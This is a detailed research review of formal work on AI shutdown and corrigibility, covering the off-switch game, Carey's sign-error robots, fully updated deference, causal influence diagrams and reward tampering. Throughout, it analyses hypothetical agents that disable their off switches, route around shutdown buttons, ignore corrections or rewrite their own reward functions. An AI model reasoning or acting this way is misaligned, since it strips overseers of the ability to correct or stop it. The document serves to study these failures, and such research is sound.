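# Formal Research on Shutdown and Agent Incentives, 2018 to 2022

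## The off-switch game with fallible humans and faulty models, 2016 to 2018

An artificial agent that maximises a fixed objective usually achieves less of it if someone turns the agent off. It therefore has an incentive to disable its off switch, even if nobody designed it to want to survive. Steve Omohundro made this argument informally in 2008. In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues posed the shutdown problem, which is how to build a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause the instruction. They called the wider property of not resisting correction or shutdown by authorised people corrigibility. At best, their designs made an agent indifferent to its off switch. A year later, a group at Berkeley looked for a positive reason for the agent to leave the switch alone, and found one in the agent's uncertainty about what its human wants.

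### The game and its theorem

The model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed has two players, a human and a robot, and one action that the robot might take. The action is worth some amount U to the human. The human knows U. The robot has only a probability distribution over it, but its whole aim is to get the human as much utility as possible. The robot moves first and has three moves:

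- It can act at once, bypassing the human (disabling the switch is one way to do this). The result is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then lets the action go ahead, for U, or presses the switch, for 0.

Write π(U) for the probability that the human lets an action of worth U go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)·U] on average, where E stands for the expected value under the robot's beliefs. Without the human, the robot can get the larger of E[U], by acting, and 0, by switching off. The gain from deferring is the difference:

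Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max(E[U], 0)

A rational human allows the action exactly when U is at least 0, so the expected value of waiting is the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. This average is at least E[U], because replacing negative values with 0 cannot lower it, and at least 0, because no negative values remain. So Δ is never negative. If the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative, Δ is strictly positive and waiting is the only optimal choice. This is the paper's theorem, and it resembles an older result in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

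Stuart Russell, who helped devise the game, illustrates it with a hotel booking, an example that Neth (2025) extends in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, a software assistant, may book Alice an expensive room. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Now suppose Rob is more confident that Alice would want the room, with values from −10 to 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still asks, as the theorem requires, but the gain from asking has fallen from 8 to 0.5.

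The theorem depends on a link between the human's decision and U. If the switch instead tripped at random and let the action through with a fixed probability p, waiting would be worth p·E[U], which is never more than the value of the better choice between acting and switching off. The robot leaves its switch alone only because a press is evidence that the action is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that designers should not make robots as unsure as possible. They consider a designer who sells robots to customers with varying tastes, each of whom gives the robot a noisy report of what the action is worth to them. A robot that treats the reports as noisier than they are waits more readily, but past a certain point it is worth less to its owner. The robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as correct statistical reasoning from the report would make it. The loss from too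 much uncertainty is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from, because a very unsure robot cannot tell which one to propose.

### Humans who press the wrong button

Rational humans are scarce, and the authors' own counterexample is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch. To model error they replace the rational human with a "noisily rational" one, for whom the probability of letting the action through follows a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve:

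π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

This human rarely errs when much is at stake and often errs when little is. The parameter β sets the amount of error. Near 0 it gives the rational human, and as it grows without limit it gives a human who flips a coin. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring becomes

Δ = σ²·E[π′(U)] − |μ|·Pr(C)

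Here π′ is the slope of the curve, which measures how closely the human's choice tracks U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot's uncertainty and the human's competence favour deferring. The robot's confidence that one option is better counts against deferring, in proportion to how often the human would overrule that option. With a mean of 1 and a flawless human, the formula gives a gain of about 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.40 when it is 2. With the same mean and a coin-flipping human, it gives a loss of 0.5 in both cases.

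A robot that is certain of the action's value, U, gains nothing by deferring to the human. If U is positive, deferring reduces the robot's expected payoff by U times the probability that the human mistakenly vetoes the action. If U is negative, deferring reduces it by the size of the harm times the probability that the human mistakenly approves the action. (The printed equation has these two cases swapped.) The robot therefore decides for itself if there is any chance of human error.

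Normal distributions and sigmoid curves are convenient, but real beliefs and real mistakes need not look like either. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both assumptions with a simple device. The human has only two options, so any irrationality comes down to some probability of picking the worse one. A human who picks the worse option behaves exactly like a perfectly rational human with the opposite utility function. One can therefore replace an irrational human by a rational one whose utility function is random, the true one with some probability and its negative otherwise. Standard game theory, which deals with rational players, then applies. Only the sign of U and the type of human matter to how the game goes, which leaves four cases once the robot has decided to wait:

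| | Human judges correctly | Human judges wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Action is good (U ≥ 0) | It goes ahead: gain | Veto: 0 |
| Action is bad (U < 0) | Veto: 0 | It goes ahead: loss |

Five numbers settle the robot's choice. Let q be the probability that the action is good, g its average value if good, and l its average loss if bad, counted as a positive amount. Let r be the probability that the human judges correctly when the action is good, and t the same probability when it is bad. Acting at once is worth q·g − (1 − q)·l. Waiting pays only in the two cases in which the action goes ahead, so it is worth q·r·g − (1 − q)·(1 − t)·l. Subtract one from the other, and the robot does better to act than to wait exactly when

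q·(1 − r)·g > (1 − q)·t·l

The left side is the good that the human would wrongly veto, and the right side is the harm that the human would rightly stop. In the original paper, the subscripts in the statement of the main theorem do not match those in the proof. The error carries over to the corollary comparing the two moves, where both terms as printed are negative or zero, so the robot could never prefer to act. The version above follows directly from the four cases.

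For example, suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human is right with probability p in either case. Acting is worth 6 − 4 = 2, and waiting is worth 6p − 4(1 − p) = 10p − 4. The robot therefore defers only if p is at least 0.6, which in the sigmoid model corresponds to a β of no more than about 25. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, the robot defers only to a human who is right at least as often as its own best guess, which here is right 60% of the time. The threshold changes when the stakes are unequal. With +10 at probability 0.9 and −50 at probability 0.1, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 14p − 5, so the robot defers to anyone who is right at least about 64% of the time, even though it is 90% sure the action is good.

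The stakes can also count against deferring to the human. In the earlier example, the hotel is worth between −10 and 90. If Alice's answer misleads at a constant rate ε, because of a bad line or because she does not admit what she wants, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε and booking outright is worth 40. As Neth points out, an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to end deference, and for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will stop deferring. Deference ends more easily here than the sigmoid model would suggest because Alice misleads as often about large matters as about small ones. Which kind of error is more realistic probably depends on the decision. People take more care over large choices, but they also misjudge large and unfamiliar ones.

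The same example shows that learning from the human's answer differs from deferring to it, although the analogy with free information treats them as the same. A robot that only learns from the answer can still choose what to do. If ε is 2% and Alice says no, Rob should still give about a 16% chance to her wanting the room. Booking is worth 45 on average if she wants it and leaves her only 5 worse off if she does not, so it remains worth nearly 3. Rob would therefore learn from her answer and book the room anyway. The theorem about free information covers only learning, which leads to the same action as deferring in the original game because the human there is never wrong.

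Neth adds that even the value of learning depends on assuming that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its beliefs by the rules of conditional probability. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases can rationally refuse free information, because the information might mislead it. Revising beliefs exactly is also computationally intractable in general, so a capable robot should assign some probability to failing at it. These points matter mainly for the word "provably" in Russell's phrase "provably beneficial AI". The misleading answers seem the more serious problem in practice, since people give them all the time.

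### Robots that learn from orders

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. A real robot would have to reduce it by watching the human, and how it does so affects whether it obeys. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. Each available action has numerical features, and the human values the action by a weighted sum of them. Only the human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from the orders so far, a procedure called inverse reinforcement learning. As before, the human is noisily rational.

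Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the current order, and the autonomy advantage is the extra reward it earns compared with a robot that follows every order. If its model of the human is correct, a robot that acts on its average estimate of the weights never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. It obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational, so always obeying an imperfect human means giving up some reward. The robot's obedience also declines over time because, as its estimates converge on the true weights, it comes to follow an order only when that order is the best one.

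The simulations used ten actions, ten features and β = 2, where β describes how error-prone the human is. Weights and features were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. In most of the simulations the robot used the maximum likelihood estimate, the weights that make the orders seen so far most probable. One advantage of this method is that a wrong β doesn't change the robot's ranking of actions, because it only scales all the estimated weights by the same factor. A wrong β can change the ranking for the theoretically optimal robot, which also uses a prior (its probabilities before any evidence). The maximum likelihood robot also defers to the human at first, following the first order whenever any weights could make that order the best choice, provided the size of the weights has a suitable upper limit.

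Milli and colleagues then studied misspecification, an error in the agent's model that the agent does not allow for, by giving the robot a wrong list of features. When the list included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than it would have been with the correct list, and it still ended up with the full autonomy advantage. When features were missing, it was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could turn negative, meaning its owner would have been better off with a robot that did as it was told. It is therefore better for designers to include too many features than too few.

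The paper's smallest example shows why missing features lead a robot to disobey. Three actions have the feature pairs (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action strictly better than both of the others. If the human orders the middle action because of a feature missing from the robot's model, the robot can only conclude that the human has made a mistake. This happens more often when the model has fewer features. Ten random actions described by ten features can each be the best under some set of weights, but with only two features, an average of nearly half the actions are not the best under any weights.

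The proposed check for misspecification uses this. For an initial period, ten orders in the simulation, the robot obeys every order. It also estimates the weights from each order alone and checks whether it would have followed that order based on the estimate. With an adequate list of features, it almost always should have. If the share of orders it would have followed is noticeably below one, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. Otherwise it begins to use its own judgement. In the simulations, this robot did better than the one without the check when features were missing and no worse when they were not. The check detects only one kind of fault and requires the rest of the robot's model to be sound.

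### A sign error and a button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a reply to the off-switch game, starts from the premise that off switches exist for cases where the rest of the model is unsound. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, supported the paper. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the general framework, later renamed "assistance games", in which a robot and a human share a reward that only the human knows. Carey changed the model of Milli and colleagues in two ways. First, the robot's reward function sometimes contains a mistake, and the robot does not know that this can happen. Second, the model has an explicit off state, which the robot enters by a shutdown action available only at certain points, called "button states".

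All the games use the same numbers, and Carey's 2018 version, revised for a conference on AI and ethics, sets them out in full for each game. The robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human knows θ, but the robot has to learn from the human's orders whether the risky path is worth 2 or −50. In 90% of robots the formula is correct. In the other 10%, a programmer has typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot believes the risky path is worth 2 or 54. Such a robot takes the risky path whatever the human says, because orders can only inform it about θ, and it believes the risky path is worth more than 1 for either value of θ. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's expected value. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected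 value is negative however the human plays. Even a human who always gives the right order gets only 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 2.5 = −1.05.

Adding a shutdown button halfway along the risky path leaves the game as bad as before. A robot that shuts down there gets 0. When the faulty robot reaches the button and receives the instruction to shut down, it weighs the instruction like any other evidence. It still expects at least 2 from continuing, so it carries on. The button fails because the robot evaluates the instruction with the same faulty reward function that the button was meant to guard against.

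Carey next considers a robot hard-coded to shut down when instructed, without calculating whether it should. This makes the game worth playing again, because the human can order the safe path first and shut down any robot that goes to the button anyway. A working robot then yields 1 and a faulty one 0, so this policy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If the human also lets the robot take the risky path when θ is 0, the expected value can rise to about 1.45 by the same calculation.

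The repair fails when Carey adds a detour that leads to the end of the risky path without passing the button. The faulty robot believes that the human would press the button only by mistake, and that mistakes of any kind happen less than 1% of the time. Because the detour carries no penalty, even that small chance of an unwanted shutdown is enough to make the robot take it, which brings back the 5% chance of losing 50. Carey also tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown, but in these games that either makes good robots shut down needlessly or works only while the detour carries a penalty.

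Carey's games do not contradict the off-switch theorem, because the theorem concerns a robot whose beliefs about U are sound, and Carey's faulty robot gives probability zero to the truth. Adam Gleave, who has worked on assistance games, remarked in a later discussion that, to his knowledge, the researchers who developed the framework never believed that it secured corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. Still, a shutdown button is a last resort, and Carey's games show how useful it is when someone would need it. The sign error is a convenient example, but a wrong prior would do the same damage, and Carey notes that a wrong discount rate (the weight the agent gives to later rewards) can cause related trouble.

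### Would a broader prior help?

Defenders of the approach reply that the robot should not have been so certain. Rohin Shah writes in *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible* that Russell thinks an agent should not assign zero probability to any hypothesis about human preferences. The agent could start with simple hypotheses and add more whenever those explain the evidence poorly, if necessary until its prior covers every computable possibility.

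This would work in Carey's own game. Suppose the robot with the sign error allowed a 10% chance that its sign was wrong. Before any instruction, it would assign a 5% probability to the case in which the risky path loses 50. The human almost always orders a shutdown in that case, and does so less than 1% of the time in every other case. Once the order came, the probability of that case would rise from 5% to more than 80%. Carrying on would then have an expected value far below zero, so the robot would shut down without being hard-coded to do so.

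But someone had to think of sign errors before a prior could include them. Carey replies that a robot made safe by a broad prior would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable, so engineers will use approximations. These would have to be free of bugs and let the robot learn the right things in every future situation where its values might go wrong. If engineers could guarantee this, they would hardly need a shutdown button.

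The check that Milli and colleagues proposed has the same problem. Carey imagines a robot whose model treats two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, and which always carries out the bad one. During the initial period, the robot sees the human choose "the action" every time. It predicts this perfectly, so it passes the check and then carries out the bad action forever. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown instructions without the check detecting a problem.

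Carey prefers a small shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify rigorously. The robot should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and some slight incentive to keep it, even when its reward function, prior or list of actions is wrong. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, presents this as an additional line of defence for systems that learn their goals, rather than a replacement for such learning. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework but did not construct one. The requirement about incentives is demanding, because even a module verified to work when a shutdown instruction arrives cannot by itself stop the robot from preventing the instruction from arriving.

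The misleading answers Neth describes cause the same problem even without a programming error. Once the robot accounts for humans sometimes giving the wrong answer, the amount of human resistance needed to stop it depends on its prior. The off-switch game was appealing because designers who could not specify human preferences correctly would not have to, but a correct prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify.

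### Deference that fades

Even a correctly programmed robot has less reason to defer to a human as it learns. In the off-switch game, the gain from deferring falls to zero as the robot's uncertainty does, and if the human makes mistakes, the gain turns negative before the uncertainty is gone. Milli and colleagues saw obedience fall over time in their simulations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. He added that a robot that expects to learn what it needs can predict that it will eventually stop needing the human, and it may protect itself in the meantime.

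Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already warned of this problem. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about U. With other sources, they warned, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the earlier case, where U is +10 or −10, deferring to a human who is right 90% of the time is worth 10 × 0.9 − 4 = 5. If the robot can instead disable the switch, find out the true value by other means and act only if it is positive, it gets 0.6 × 10 = 6. It therefore has an incentive to disable the switch even though it starts out as uncertain as a robot that defers.

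The original game hides this partly because it ends after one decision. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examined longer games in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*. In one, the robot has a hundred rounds and two possible actions, worth −1 and +1 to the human. It proposes the bad action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that this action is bad, but it stays on because it has 99 rounds left in which it might find a better one. This is easy to fix by letting the human also answer "wait", so that an instruction to shut down can only mean that nothing the robot could do is worth having. Two other problems are harder to fix. People judge long plans less reliably than single actions, so a robot that proposes long plans has more reason to discount their verdicts. It could ask about every small step instead, but each question takes up the human's time, and a robot that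 accounts for this will sometimes act without asking. Freedman and Gleave suspect that some of this behaviour is harmless, and would like a theory of approximate corrigibility that could be used to determine when. Other variants of the game let each side see only part of the situation, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), or treat the shutdown instruction as a signal, as in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

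Shah thinks a robot that stays on in order to learn need not be bad at all. If the robot disables its button and then does nothing until it understands what people want, that is "hardly a catastrophic" outcome. For a really bad outcome, the robot must become confident in the wrong reward, which again depends on its prior.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the point directly in October 2022, in an exchange that the blog Astral Codex Ten published in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). The post's example was a machine that has come to believe that humans want the universe full of paperclips and is unsure only of the colour. Russell objected that such a machine must have started with a prior that gave every other human wish a probability of zero, which nobody proposes to build. A machine with a weak prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky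 replied that a machine stops deferring when it no longer expects to find evidence worth looking for, well before it is certain. For any learning rule that people can now write down, he expected the machine's best estimate at that point to be far from what humans value. He argued that nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, but that nobody could switch off one whose rule contained a mistake.

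The blog's author thought the central question was whether the machine can end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence will correct. None of the formal results of 2016 to 2018 settles this, because each takes the robot's prior as given. Russell offered a fallback: if the prior excludes the truth but includes something 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value that a machine with the right values would bring them, probably far more than they could achieve alone. That may well be true, but it is a reason for people to be content with a machine that will not switch off, and it gives the machine no new reason to let anyone switch it off.

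## Reading incentives from causal diagrams, 2019 to 2022

Every result about the off-switch game depends on the robot's prior, the human's error rate and the size of the stakes. Designers seldom know these numbers, but they are more likely to know which parts of a system affect which others, for instance whether the robot can reach its button or whether a press changes its reward. From 2019, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at the universities of Oxford and Toronto worked out what they could conclude about an agent's incentives from this causal knowledge alone.

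In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) adapted the causal influence diagram (CID) from the influence diagrams that decision analysts draw to help people choose well. They used it to predict what a machine that chooses well would try to learn and control. Earlier studies of shutdown, reward tampering and similar problems had often relied on a mathematical model built for a single problem.

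### Nodes, arrows and interventions

A CID is a graph in which arrows connect variables and never form a loop. It has three kinds of node:

- Decision nodes, drawn as squares, are the agent's choices.
- Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds in most of the papers, are numbers whose expected sum the agent maximises.
- Chance nodes, drawn as circles, are everything else. Later papers call them structure nodes.

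An arrow into a chance or utility node means that one variable directly affects another. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows the variable's value when it decides. A policy is a rule for choosing a decision, and it can depend only on variables with a link into that decision.

The 2019 paper uses the example of a program that recommends a daily calorie intake to maximise a user's fitness. Calorie intake and physical activity both affect fitness. The program cannot observe physical activity, but it receives a step count from a tracker, which depends on activity, and an estimate of walking distance, which another component calculates from the step count. The graph contains only these dependencies. Adding probabilities and payoffs turns it into a model, and many models share the same graph.

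An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces whatever normally determines the variable X with the constant x and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Forcing the step count to 20,000 would change the recommendation but not the user's activity. A "soft" intervention replaces X's mechanism with another that has the same inputs, as a firmware update does when it makes the tracker more accurate.

Some questions about incentives ask what an agent would have done if one thing had been different and all chance events had been the same. To answer them, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) combined influence diagrams with the structural causal models of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In these models, all randomness comes from outside variables that the diagram omits. Each variable in the diagram is a fixed function of its parents (the variables with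 arrows into it) and its own outside variable. One can therefore hold the outside variables fixed, change one thing and recompute the rest. A structural causal influence model (SCIM, pronounced "skim") leaves the decision's function blank, and the agent fills it in with a policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

### Four incentives and their tests

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the standard definitions. They cover an agent that makes a single decision.

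| Concept | What it means for a variable X | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could expect more utility if it saw X before deciding | Information can flow between X and a utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the agent's other observations |
| Response incentive | Every optimal policy changes its decision under some intervention on X | A directed path leads from X to the decision, after deletion of useless information links |
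| Value of control | The agent could expect more utility if it chose how X is set | A directed path leads from X to a utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision can change the agent's utility by way of X | A directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility |

The test for value of information applies only to variables that the decision does not affect, and it uses a standard rule called d-separation. Under this rule, information flows along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, unless the agent observes the variable in the middle. It flows between two causes of a common effect only if the agent observes that effect or something further downstream. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm. The two events are unrelated, but once the agent hears the alarm, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar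 less likely.

In the fitness example, the step count passes this test because information about fitness reaches it through physical activity. Physical activity also passes, although the program cannot observe it. The walking estimate fails because it adds nothing if the program already has the step count. An optimal policy can ignore such an observation, so the tests for response incentives and value of control begin by deleting its information link.

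After that deletion, a path still leads from physical activity through the step count to the recommendation, so the graph allows a response incentive on physical activity. Designers want a response incentive on some variables, such as a shutdown button, but not on others. For example, if a university uses a program to predict applicants' grades, a response incentive on race means that under every optimal policy, changing an applicant's race could change the prediction. In *Agent Incentives*, race affects the prediction only through the applicant's high school, so the university can remove the incentive by withholding the school's name from the program.

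Paths that give value of control may pass through the decision. For instance, the program would benefit from better tracker firmware because a more accurate step count would improve its recommendations. But it cannot change the firmware, so there is no instrumental control incentive. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, an online summary of the work, limits that concept to what the agent is "both interested and able to control".

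Formally, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if two utilities differ in expectation. The first is U, the utility the agent gets under an optimal policy. The second is the utility it would get if X alone behaved as though the agent had made some other decision d, while everything else followed its actual decision. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, a later review by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains this by supposing that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects it in every other way. The incentive exists if the first copy makes a difference to utility.

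*Agent Incentives* proves that all four tests are sound and complete. Soundness means that if a graph fails the test, no model with that graph has the incentive. Completeness means that if a graph passes, at least one model with that graph has the incentive, so a stricter test based on the graph alone would wrongly rule out some incentives. Finding the required path in a graph therefore shows only that the incentive is possible.

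The completeness proof for instrumental control incentives constructs a model for any graph with a path from the decision through X to a utility. The decision is 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the agent chooses 1 and gets 1. If X had taken the value it takes when the agent chooses 0, the agent would have got 0. This model therefore has the incentive, though others with the same graph may not.

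In 2021, James Fox and colleagues released PyCID, an open-source Python library for working with causal influence diagrams. It helps with graphs that are too large to check easily by eye.

### Two shutdown diagrams

Suppose an agent must decide whether to continue a task or stop. It first sees a button, B, which a human presses or leaves alone according to a judgement, H, of whether the task is harmful. Arrows run from H to B, from B to the decision, and from the decision to utility. Suppose an arrow also runs from H to utility, because the agent loses utility by continuing a task that the human judges harmful. The button is then worth seeing because it carries information about utility through H. The information link from B to the decision therefore stays, and the graph allows a response incentive on B.

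For example, suppose the human judges the task harmful with probability 0.2 and presses the button exactly in those cases. Stopping is worth 0. Continuing is worth 5 if the task is fine and −10 if it is harmful. An agent that can't see the button would continue, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. An agent that sees the button can stop after a press and continue otherwise, which raises the expected value to 0.8 × 5 = 4, so every optimal policy obeys the button.

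If the arrow from H to utility is removed, a button press no longer carries information about what the agent stands to gain or lose. The information link from B is then useless, and deleting it leaves no path from B to the decision. Some optimal policy therefore ignores the button, so there is no response incentive, whatever the payoffs. Deference in the off-switch game likewise depended on the information a press carried.

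The agent may not obey even when the graph has an arrow from H to utility. If continuing is worth 5 when the task is fine and 1 when it is harmful, the agent continues in either case. Carey's robot with the sign error was in this situation, although a correctly programmed robot with the same graph follows the order. A response incentive also does not guarantee the right response. If continuing is worth −10 when the task is fine and 5 when it is harmful, the agent continues only after a press.

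A different diagram covers tampering. The agent decides whether to disable the button before anyone can press it. The decision affects whether a press occurs, and a press affects utility, so a path leads from the decision through B to utility. The graph therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on the button. Suppose the human presses a working button with probability 0.3, the task yields a utility of 10 without a press and 0 with one, and disabling the button reduces utility by 1. The expected utility is 7 if the agent leaves the button alone and 9 if it disables the button, so the agent disables it.

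If disabling the button instead reduced the agent's utility by 4, disabling it would yield only 6, and the agent would leave the button alone. By the definition, the agent would still have an instrumental control incentive, though one too weak to change what it does. Its utility would be 10 rather than 7 if the button alone behaved as though disabled, without the loss of 4. If shutdown were worth 12 to the agent, the same path would instead give it a reason to get its button pressed, which the shutdown problem also rules out.

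A designer wants the button to have a response incentive but no instrumental control incentive. The diagram in which the agent sees the button has this combination, but only because the agent cannot tamper with the button. Arrows cannot form a loop, so an agent with one decision cannot both see the button beforehand and affect it. The agent would still benefit from control, since its expected utility would rise from 4 to 5 if the human always judged the task to be fine. If it had an earlier decision that could influence the human, it might use that decision to do so. Analysing an agent that can tamper now and receive instructions later requires a diagram with at least two decisions. Carey and Everitt later used such diagrams to define a property they called shutdown instructability.

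### What counts as an incentive

The 2019 paper had only two concepts, "observation incentives" and "intervention incentives", which correspond to value of information and value of control. Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that these definitions include things the agent could never achieve. A chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even with no way to cause it. A pilot would have an observation incentive for the aircraft's altitude even if the sensors were broken beyond repair.

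Everitt, Ortega and colleagues knew of this problem but thought the broad definition was still useful, because a designer's diagram only approximates reality and a capable agent may find a route the designer left out. They cite a version of Super Mario in which certain sequences of moves make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to rewrite its own score. The possibility of such routes seems a good reason to know what an agent would like to control, even though it seems of little use for predicting what the agent will do.

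The 2020 paper therefore added two narrower concepts, "control incentives" and response incentives, which require a causal path from or to the agent's decision. *Agent Incentives* kept all four concepts but returned to the older names for the two broader ones, value of information and value of control. It also renamed control incentives "instrumental control incentives" because the agent controls the variable as a means of gaining utility.

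The change matters for question-answering systems. A system rewarded for correct answers might make its own predictions come true, for instance by predicting a bankruptcy and so frightening off investors. Stuart Armstrong proposed a "counterfactual oracle" to prevent this. For each question, someone tosses a biased coin. On heads, people read the answer and the system's reward is always 0. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the system later gets 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. Under the 2019 definition, the system still has an intervention incentive on the state of the world when the coin lands tails, because that state affects its reward. It has no instrumental control incentive in either case, because after heads no path leads from the world to the reward, and after tails none leads from the answer to the world.

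The narrower definition also has a gap, shown by a program that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the program has a control incentive on the opinions. Carey, Langlois and colleagues suggest rewarding it instead for clicks predicted from a fixed model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path through the changed opinions. Koen Holtman pointed out in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* that his counterfactual planning method uses a similar construction for agents that act many times.

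In that post, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman (2021) criticised the click example. They pointed out that a program can push opinions systematically in one direction without any incentive to do so, if the opinions and its reward carry information about each other. The 2020 paper contains a related warning about proxies. If two variables usually move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other. Even when a missing path rules out influence as a means to an end, influence can still occur as a side effect.

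### Agents that can change their own rewards

The most detailed application of the diagrams concerns agents that interfere with the process that rewards them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model with states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, in which an agent acts step by step. The paper then lets the reward function change over time. At step t the agent observes the reward R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world and Θ_t is the reward function installed at that step. The designers intended R(S_t; Θ*), where Θ* is the correct function. Users can correct the installed function, but the agent's actions can also affect it. Preventing a correction is therefore both a kind of tampering and a failure of corrigibility.

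Their example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the installed reward function rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. A user standing near the agent will correct the function if the agent passes by. Elsewhere in the grid, two tiles let the agent flip the value of rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1. A standard agent sets both to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, a path leads from the agent's first action through the next reward function to the rewards.

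One remedy, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007, is for the agent to evaluate its plans with its current reward function. An agent at step k then maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k) over future steps, so it gains nothing by installing a function that gives higher rewards. However, if someone changes the function later, the agent will pursue a different objective. Its incentives around shutdown depend on whether it takes such changes into account when it plans.

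An agent that considers how a correction to its reward function would change its later actions will see that those actions would work against its present goal. It therefore has an incentive to preserve its reward function, as Omohundro argued in 2008. In the grid example, it walks around the user and collects rocks. If an agent instead plans as though it would control all its later actions under its present goal, no path in the causal diagram leads from the future reward function to its objective, so it neither seeks nor avoids the correction. It passes the user on its way and collects diamonds after the correction. Everitt and colleagues call the first design "TI-considering" and the second "TI-ignoring", where TI stands for time-inconsistency.

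They also examine agents that try to learn the correct reward function. "Direct learning" agents, which include the assistance-game robots of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, maximise the intended reward and treat the user's actions as evidence about it. "Counterfactual" agents maximise the reward function that the user would have installed if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does in the grid |
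|---|---|---|
| Standard | The rewards it will observe | Changes both settings and collects rocks and diamonds |
| TI-considering | Its current reward function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| TI-ignoring | Its current reward function, as though it would never change | Passes the user and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The intended reward, which it infers from the user | Goes to the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
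| Counterfactual | The function that a safe policy would have led to | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

The direct learner behaves this way only if it knows it can trust the user's correction, and the counterfactual agent only if it has already learned how the user makes corrections. Unlike the TI-ignoring agent, both can plan ahead for a correction. They also have an incentive to obtain more information, which is mostly welcome but could extend to interrogating the user by force. If a direct learner's prior or its model of how users behave is wrong, it may dismiss a correction it should have accepted, as Carey's robots did. A counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the designs. An agent could learn the reward function while ignoring possible changes to the learning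 process, so that users could still replace that process if it went wrong.

All these conclusions depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. For the TI-ignoring agent, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, and it must score only states of the world, not later versions of itself. For the TI-considering agent, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world will develop. These conditions can fail in practice. For instance, if others can inspect an agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

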